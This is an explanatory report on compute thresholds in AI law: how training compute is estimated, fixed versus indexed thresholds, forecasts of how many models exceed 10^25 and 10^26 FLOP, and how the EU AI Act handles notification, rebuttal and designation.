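# Fixed and moving thresholds in AI regulation

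## Training compute, legal thresholds and what it means to index one

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually reserve their heavier duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting incidents to a regulator, for a small group of the most advanced models. The usual rule for deciding which models belong to this group is a threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for reporting duties at 10^26 operations. A model subject to such duties is called a covered model.

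Both thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them, but developers use more compute to train their largest models every year and get more capability from each operation. Some laws and proposals therefore use a threshold that changes according to a rule. Whether a threshold should move, and in which direction, depends on how compute relates to what a model can do and on why a government wants to regulate the model.

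### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations performed per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip then common in AI data centres. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real runs take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, put typical utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent of the peak, at which the same run would take between nine weeks and half a year.

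Chips, speed, time and utilisation give one way to estimate training compute. The other starts from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

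training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In an example from its guidelines, reported by PPC Land, the European Commission estimates that a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula's result.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters), falls just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and that its initial training used 33 trillion tokens. Each token passes through only 49 billion of those parameters, and only these active parameters count towards training compute. The compute for initial training is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3 per cent below the threshold.

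V4-Pro is so close to the threshold that the counting method could determine whether it crosses. The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation, and a correction of that size would push V4-Pro over the threshold. Counting post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could also push it over. A recital of the AI Act includes post-training in the count. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 per cent and developers repeat it many times on the same model.

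Outsiders often have much less information, because many leading developers publish neither a model's parameter count nor the number of tokens it was trained on. In those cases, Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large public database of models, infers compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

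### Why lawmakers count compute

Training compute is an indirect measure of the risk that concerns legislators. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they still recommend it as an initial filter. They argue that crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and that the test results should then determine which precautions the model needs.

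The main argument for using training compute is that it can be estimated before training starts. A regulator that wants good security in place during training has to know beforehand which runs count, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers plan the size of a large run in advance because it costs so much. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had already asked for a definition that a developer could apply before starting, and offered 10^26 FLOP as one simple candidate.

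Training compute has other advantages as a threshold. The company that rents out the chips can check how much was used without seeing the developer's code. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but it cannot cut compute with the same methods without making the model worse. A compute threshold also exempts developers with little money. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chip time would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, using rental rates they admit were optimistic.

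Compute has tracked capability quite well among the best language models and rather badly below them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Across the whole set, compute explained about a third of the differences in score. For the best models, they put its share at 80 to 90 per cent. That figure comes from a breakdown of just two record holders, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which limits how far it generalises. But it is consistent with their finding that the compute behind the top models rose almost 5,000-fold, while improvements in method across the field were worth a factor of 7.5. Among less capable models, one company could produce two whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 40.

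Training compute may be a better guide to the best performance a model can reach than to its actual performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger models sometimes score below smaller ones before post-training, but the best score attainable after post-training rises steadily with pre-training compute. Developers differ in how close they get to that limit. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes. DeepSeek used about a fiftieth as much compute for V4-Pro and judged the model to be three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning.

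So "the frontier" can mean either the models that lead in compute at a given time or those that lead in capability. The gap between the two groups may be widening. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, although more compute in initial training still helps.

### Lines that stay and lines that move

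A fixed threshold is a legal cutoff whose number stays the same until someone amends it. It counts as fixed even if a regulator has the power or duty to revisit it. The AI Act and Executive Order 14110 both set a fixed number and instructed officials to update it.

An indexed threshold moves by rule with some measured quantity, without a new decision. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to the familiar case of a sum of money in a statute that rises with the consumer price index. If officials do nothing, a fixed threshold stays the same even if it is outdated, while an indexed one keeps moving even if the index has become a poor fit.

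The simplest index is the largest training run so far. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) use the term "frontier-connected" for a threshold that covers every model within a set distance of that record. In their illustration, the regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and any model trained during the period is covered if it uses at least a tenth of that model's training compute. Developers therefore know the threshold in advance. With Grok 4 as the record, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the European threshold but fall below this one.

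An indexed threshold can fall as well as rise. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a formula to lower the threshold as new models' test results reveal better training methods. Erben and colleagues mention tying it to the growth trend of the leading models as a group, which would make it less sensitive to a single unusual training run. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override any such rule, since no formula can account in advance for what they will learn about the risks.

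### Three rates of change

Training compute has grown fastest for the largest runs. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year since 2010. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, a fixed threshold that starts level with the largest run is about a tenth of the largest run's compute after 17 months. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. Epoch AI dated the first model over 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and expected around 30 by the start of 2027.

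This growth rate may not last. Part of the growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond roughly nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. Another part came from a few companies taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total chip production once that share is large. If growth slows, a threshold indexed to actual runs would rise more slowly too, while one that a statute raised fivefold every year would soon be too high to cover anyone.

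Hardware price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys, has risen more slowly, by 49 per cent a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI. This lets more developers afford a model with a given amount of compute, but does not make that model more dangerous. A developer with a constant budget will still cross a fixed threshold eventually, while falling further behind the leaders, who also benefit from cheaper computation and whose training spending has been growing 3.5-fold a year.

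Meanwhile, improvements in training methods allow more capable models to fall below a fixed compute threshold each year. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year in Epoch AI's central estimate, with a wide range of two to six. DeepSeek provided an example within 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion, and whose base version matches V4-Pro's in the company's own tests. Each token of training therefore takes a third as much compute or less.

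### What the line is for

One reason to regulate a model is what it can do. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen poses that risk whether it is the first such model or the fiftieth, and whether its training took 10^26 operations or 10^24. On this view, the law should keep the capability level fixed and lower the compute threshold as methods improve. A more direct approach would be a capability threshold, based on what tests show a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the safety policy of the developer Anthropic, which ties safety measures to specific capabilities. But these tests come after training, so a falling compute threshold would have to serve as a proxy until a model can be tested.

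Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. Defenders can use new models too, and institutions adapt, so a capability that was alarming one year might do less damage a few years later. Lowering the threshold also brings in ever smaller developers, including start-ups and universities, and gives the regulator ever more models to examine.

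The second reason is that people know least about the first model at a new scale, because particular abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, even when average error falls smoothly. If that is the concern, the threshold should move with the leading models. *Frontier AI Regulation* contains a version of this idea, which is to regulate only models that go beyond those already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise describes a compute threshold that should "rise over time" and catch only a few systems. Limited staff is another reason to focus on the leading models. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found few models at the leading edge of compute at any time, and Erben and colleagues would aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced.

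This second argument has a gap. A threshold tied to the largest training run stops covering a model once others have grown bigger, whether or not anyone has found it harmless. Suppose tests on the leading models find a dangerous ability, and two years later other developers reach it with a tenth of the compute. The threshold will already have risen above their models. The argument for watching the leading models was that their dangers were unknown, which is no longer true of this one. A related problem, raised by Anderljung and colleagues, is that a model trained with less compute than a known-safe one may still be riskier if it uses a better algorithm or better data.

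Kumar and Manning leave the choice of design open, because it turns partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The two answers diverge quickly. Suppose that both lines start at 10^25 FLOP, that the largest runs grow fivefold a year, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three:

| Years elapsed | Line that follows the largest runs | Line that stays at one capability | Ratio |
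|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |

A training compute threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would soon stop tracking both the capability it was meant to catch and the models a regulator would want to see first. After two years, it would miss models that reached that capability with a ninth of the compute, and it would cover others trained with only 1/25 as much compute as the regulator's priority models.

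## How many models cross 10^25 and 10^26

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, no released model had reached its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest known model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had used about a fifth of that by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers had to report planned and ongoing training, so the threshold was aimed at models that did not exist yet. It counted only training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the European AI Act addressed the compute a model uses to answer questions.

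The revocation came on 20 January 2025, before any released model was known to have crossed the threshold. Rahman and colleagues had calculated in April 2024 that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually. The first known model to pass it, xAI's Grok-3, came out slightly later, in February 2025, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The threshold remained in use after the revocation, since California's SB 53 and the federal diffusion rule of January 2025 both adopted it.

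A handful of models exceeded 10^22 FLOP in 2020, and by 2024 hundreds did. Rahman and colleagues found that at every scale they examined from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, once one model had been trained, others followed at an increasing rate. They suggested that thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the most advanced models. Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimate how quickly the same thing will happen at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

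### Dividing up a compute budget

In their April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning first project how much compute the world will devote to AI in each year up to 2028. They then allot only part of it to training, because the same kinds of chips also run finished models for users. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, based on how each year's training compute was split between larger and smaller models from 2017 to 2023.

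The last step starts from the size of the year's largest model. Kumar and Manning set this size with a parameter they call the "largest model share", the fraction of a year's total training compute that goes into that model.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parameter works. Suppose that developers spend 10^27 FLOP on training in one year and that the largest model share is 20 per cent. The largest model then uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the year's compute goes into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and that these use 5 × 10^25 FLOP on average. There are then twelve of them:

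(0.6 × 10^27) ÷ (5 × 10^25) = 12

Only some of the twelve exceed 10^26. Next year the budget grows fivefold and the shares stay the same. The largest model now uses 10^27 FLOP, and its group again has twelve members, with an average of 2.5 × 10^26. All twelve now exceed the fixed threshold of 10^26, which is at the bottom of the group's range. The bigger budget has made the models near the top larger without increasing their number.

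The count depends on the largest model's share of compute. If that share were 40 per cent instead of 20, and the other models were scaled up to match, the same total compute would be enough for only half as many models near the top. A forecaster who expects a few giant training runs will therefore predict fewer covered models near the frontier than one who expects many medium-sized runs, even if they agree on total compute.

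Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 45 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 7 models by the end of 2025 and 81 by the end of 2028, with an interval of 45 to 148. All figures are cumulative. The median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 is nearly twice that for models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025.

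### Faster than linear, slower than exponential

In this forecast, each year adds more models than the year before. Kumar and Manning counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, so their median implies 21 new ones in 2025 and an average of 40 a year from then until the end of 2028. Percentage growth slows, however, from 88 per cent in 2025 to about 54 per cent a year afterwards, whereas an exponential trend would have kept it constant.

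This is consistent with exponential growth in the compute behind the largest models. When the largest run grows by the same factor every year, the gap between it and a fixed threshold widens by the same number of orders of magnitude every year, so another slice of the size distribution moves above the threshold. In the same forecast, the number of models close to the largest run stays almost level, so the additional models have to come from these newly included slices.

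If every slice held the same number of models, the yearly intake would rise by a fixed amount and the total would grow roughly with the square of time. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^25 look much like this. An intake of 21 models in 2025 that rises by nine or ten each year produces a total of 165 at the end of 2028. The total would grow exponentially only if each slice held a constant multiple of the number in the slice above it.

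Kumar and Manning also ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the models recorded in those years. This is a weak test because their distribution of model sizes comes from data that includes the same years. A good match would show that the method can reproduce its own inputs, but would be weaker evidence that it forecasts well.

### Starting from the largest run

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) worked in the opposite direction, first estimating the size of each year's largest training run and then filling in the smaller models below it.

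The calculation has six inputs. Three determine how much compute the largest training run uses: the money invested in the computing cluster, the price-performance of the hardware, and the length of the run. The starting values are a cluster worth about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and a run of 100 days. The fourth input is the distribution of model sizes from 2010 to 2024, with each size expressed as a fraction of the largest run at the time. The fifth, the number of models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, adjusts the upper end of that distribution. The sixth is the number of notable models released in a year. A simulation draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts those above each threshold.

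Epoch AI varied three of these inputs to produce conservative, median and aggressive scenarios. The median scenario extends past trends: each year, training compute grows 4.6-fold and the number of notable models grows 18 per cent. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters they are already building, and investment then stops growing. In the aggressive scenario, investors come to expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

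| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios rest partly on judgement. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and chose trajectories that roughly matched those forecasts. A first version assumed that the largest cluster would cost $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Training all the resulting models would have taken an implausible amount of electricity, so Epoch AI lowered both figures.

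A legislature that amended its statute once to raise the threshold tenfold would face much the same problem again within about two years. In the median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than the first above 10^26, and there are more than 100 by 2030. The first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on how investment develops.

In the first years, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many developers keep up with the leader. By 2030 this hardly matters, because 10^26 FLOP has become an ordinary size for a notable model, and the count depends mainly on the total number of models and the distribution of their sizes. That distribution is a weakness of the forecast, since using the one from 2010 or from 2017 instead of the long-run average can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two. Hardware prices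 and the length of training runs make little difference.

Epoch AI's test of its method was stricter than Kumar and Manning's because it excluded the years being predicted from the data. Using only data up to 2022, the method predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. However, the test replaced the investment calculation with a simple extrapolation of training compute, so it did not measure how well anyone can predict spending on clusters.

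### Why the forecasts differ

The two forecasts are close for the end of 2025, when Kumar and Manning's median is 7 models above 10^26 FLOP and Epoch AI's is 10. Epoch AI's forecast then grows faster. Its median reaches 80 at the start of 2028, while Kumar and Manning's reaches 81 at the end of that year. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 gives about 140 or 150 models at the end of 2028, which is near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

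Much of this probably comes from how each method limits the number of models. Kumar and Manning divide a finite compute budget among models, so every large model leaves less for the others. Epoch AI takes the number of models from a separate trend and expresses their sizes as fractions of the largest run, so a bigger largest run makes all the other models bigger too. It uses total compute only afterwards, in its electricity check. In the median scenario, total compute is about five times the largest run, which means a largest model share of about 20 per cent. The two methods also use historical patterns from different periods, 2010 to 2024 in one case and 2017 to 2023 in the other.

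Even so, the gap between the two medians is smaller than the gap between Epoch AI's scenarios, which differ by a factor of eight at the start of 2027. The percentage growth rate also falls over time in both forecasts. Epoch AI's median count triples during 2026 but grows by about 70 per cent a year between 2028 and 2030.

Both are also likely to be too low for a threshold that has fallen far behind the frontier. Epoch AI forecasts only "notable" models, which it defines as those that improved on the state of the art, gathered more than 1,000 citations, had more than a million monthly users, were historically important or cost more than $1 million to develop. Frontier models almost always qualify, but a competent, unremarkable model with a hundredth of the compute may not, and outsiders may never hear of it. Kumar and Manning's figures may have the same bias.

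In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest run. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 were both notable and had a specific compute estimate, as the forecast requires. The forecasting method therefore covered only about a quarter of the known models above 10^23 FLOP.

Undercounting was not a serious problem for the 10^26 threshold in 2025, because only the largest runs had passed it. But if the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's level, they will be 100 times larger than 10^26 FLOP by early 2027, and Epoch AI warns that a fourfold undercount is possible at a threshold that far below the largest runs. The forecast of 235 models by 2030 may therefore be much too low even if every trend behind it holds. The cost criterion should reduce the undercount somewhat, because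 a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost more than $1 million for years to come, but it only helps if the developer makes the model public and reveals enough for someone to estimate the cost.

### The record so far

Counts of models above 10^25 FLOP from the first half of 2025 fit the forecast. The total rose from 24 models at the end of 2024 to about 30 by April 2025 in Kumar and Manning's count. Epoch AI lists 33, the newest from around the middle of 2025. Another half-year at that pace would have brought the total to about 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45.

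No comparable count exists for 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI's list still ended with the models of mid-2025, so its latest count for the European threshold is still 33. The list contains two models with numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4, which came out later and still has the most training compute in Epoch AI's data, brings the total to three.

Three is far below the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI's median scenario projects for the start of 2027, and well below the 10 in its conservative scenario. Undisclosed training runs must account for part of the gap, but there may also be fewer models than projected. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses a disclosure by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. If a leading developer can stay at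 the frontier of capability with models of that size, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP is probably growing more slowly than the median scenario assumed.

The compute of the largest known training run has not grown as expected either. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the largest run would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, a year after Grok 4. No public estimate is close to that. Developers may have trained such models without saying so, or they may have used their additional chips for post-training, research and serving users. Which explanation is right matters for the forecasts, because they estimate every other model's compute relative to the largest run.

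### How much rests on outside estimates

Epoch AI grades the 33 models in its list by how much it knows about each one. Nine have high-precision estimates, based for example on a published parameter count and amount of training data. Fourteen have low-precision estimates, and the other ten are speculative, including eight with no compute figure. OpenAI's o1 is on the list because it was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had enough chips to train at that scale. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out. The count would be 9 with only the high-precision entries and 55 with every doubtful case included.

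Those extremes are not equally plausible, since nobody seriously doubts that GPT-4.5 used more than 10^25 FLOP. But eight of the fourteen low-precision estimates are close to the threshold, at no more than 2.2 × 10^25. The evidence is especially weak for Inflection-2.5. Its developer reported using 40 per cent as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch AI lists it at exactly 10^25 because it assumes the model needed at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, for which the developer had published a figure of 10^25.

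Inferring compute from benchmark scores can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. In Epoch AI's test of the method, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator that relied on the estimate would have treated the model as covered. Direct calculation is better but still far from exact. In Epoch AI's wider database, even a "confident" record may be off by a factor of three in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one by a factor of thirty.

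Errors of this size matter even more at 10^26 because so few models exceed it. Kumar and Manning counted two in April 2025, before Claude Opus 4 was released. Epoch AI also lists two, but one is Claude Opus 4, so at least one of the models Kumar and Manning counted has no Epoch AI estimate above 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. It is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and half of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is below the threshold.

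Anthropic's disclosure provided a rare chance to check such guesses against information from a developer. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind on LessWrong, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably stayed below 10^26, which would make the earlier guess at least three times too high. Nesov still expects Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to exceed 10^26.

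Part of the revision concerned the number format used in training. Chips perform more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. An Nvidia H100 reaches 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. An outsider who knows exactly which chips a company used, and for how long, can still misestimate the training compute by a factor of two. This uncertainty affects forecasts of how many models a law will cover, but not the counts that the law requires from developers, who know the format, the utilisation and the length of their own runs.

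### From models counted to models regulated

Even with a perfect count of models above a threshold, a regulator would not know how many it has to supervise. The AI Act applies only to models that a company places on the European market, and its threshold concerns only general-purpose models. The 33 models Epoch AI counted include three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3) and Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Whether the Act covers each of these is a legal question that can't be answered from compute alone.

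A law may also count models differently from Epoch AI, which counts training runs. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Guidelines for the AI Act that Epoch AI cites would treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. As developers put more compute into post-training, more variants could pass that test, and the number of legally distinct models would grow faster than the number of new training runs.

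The forecasts count every model ever released, including those that developers later withdraw. They leave out models that companies use internally and never announce, which a duty to report planned training runs, such as the one in the 2023 order, would have covered. Epoch AI also notes that its projections do not account for the effect of regulation. A developer may train just below the threshold to avoid the duties.

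A regulator's workload also depends on the number of companies, because one safety policy or incident-reporting system can cover all of a developer's models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. If the count rises because these three release models more often, the regulator will have no new companies to oversee. If it rises because newcomers train at 10^25 FLOP years after the leaders did, the regulator will have to oversee many small organisations whose models are no longer near the frontier. Neither forecast separates the two cases, and Epoch AI lists the number of developers among the things to forecast next.

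## The EU AI Act: a relative definition behind a fixed number

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for a definition that contains no number. *Article 3* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, and it limits systemic risk to models with such capabilities. A model's legal status therefore depends on what other developers have achieved, and could change even if the model does not.

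Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A legal presumption holds until someone disproves it, so a model above this threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider (the company that places it on the European market) objects.

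Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

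### Notification and rebuttal

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, because they reserve chips well in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they notify the Commission at once, possibly before the model exists; otherwise, they keep counting through training and later updates.

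With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, mainly by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. It does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has risks that somebody must keep assessing.

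The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

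A provider that notifies before training has little evidence to rebut the presumption, because it has no trained model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned model's architecture and functions with those of existing models, but the comparison would have to be convincing enough to overturn the presumption.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not require it to publish the arguments that providers submit or its answers to them. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a rebuttal has succeeded. The main sign would be a model's absence from the list, which could also mean that the provider never notified the Commission or does not offer the model in Europe.

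### When the leaders improve

The European Commission says the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed, and it expects that level to change as models improve. It compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a developer notifies the Commission in late 2026 of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, that was more than half the compute used by the largest known model. Grok 4 has since used about 40 times as much. The presumption still applies to the new model, but the developer has a better case for rebuttal than it would have had in 2023, and that case should improve as the largest models use more compute. If the threshold stays where it is, rebuttals that Article 52 treats as exceptional could become common.

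However, the difference in compute overstates this case, because a developer with good methods can stay close to the leaders with far less compute, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. If V4-Pro had clearly crossed the threshold, DeepSeek could have argued that the model did not match the leaders. The Commission could have replied that a model a few months behind is still among the most advanced. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many models belong to that group or how far behind a model must be to fall outside it.

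A bigger problem is that a provider presents its arguments with its notification, and Article 52 provides for later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model individually. A model might be among the leaders when its provider notifies the Commission in September 2025, and be overtaken by many others within two years. The Act sets out no procedure by which the provider can then ask to be released, although a newcomer that notifies an equally capable model in 2027 could rebut the presumption straight away. The older model's provider might argue that its model no longer meets the relative definition, but the Commission would have no deadline to answer, and the provider's duties would continue in the meantime.

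Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If that period also covers notification, the Commission would compare a model from 2024 with the leading models of 2027, and the provider should find it easy to rebut the presumption. A company that released a similar model a few weeks after the cut-off date would have had to make its case in 2025, when the leading models were much weaker.

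### Designation below 10^25

An efficiently trained model can match the most advanced models with less than 10^25 FLOP. It then meets the definition of high-impact capabilities, but its provider has no duty to notify. On the European Commission's reading, the Act currently requires notification only when a model crosses the compute threshold or a provider substantially modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

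The Commission can designate such a model itself, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the types of input and output. Where the compute is unknown, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training.

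A model's influence also depends on how many people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports on a study, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that offers a way to measure this. By that measure, a widely used model could pose a systemic risk even after better-trained models had surpassed it.

The duties for a designated model start when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal. The provider of a model designated below the threshold therefore has recurring chances to get it removed from the regime, while the provider of a model that crossed the threshold can contest the classification only when it notifies the Commission.

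### Counting compute under the guidelines

The guidelines add a lower threshold, which separates general-purpose models from others. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10^23 FLOP.

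The figure comes from a recital of the Act that describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. To translate this into compute, the Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One of them has only 600 million parameters but used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. If developers keep training small models on more data, more models well below a billion parameters will cross the lower threshold.

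For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that only score the main model's answers. In distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the provider can also leave out the compute used to train the larger model, even though much of the smaller model's ability can come from that training.

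These rules could decide the status of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose initial training fell about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short of the threshold. The model has 49 billion active parameters, and training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so training it on another trillion tokens would make up the difference. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so DeepSeek could also reach the threshold by having V4-Pro write three trillion tokens of private training data.

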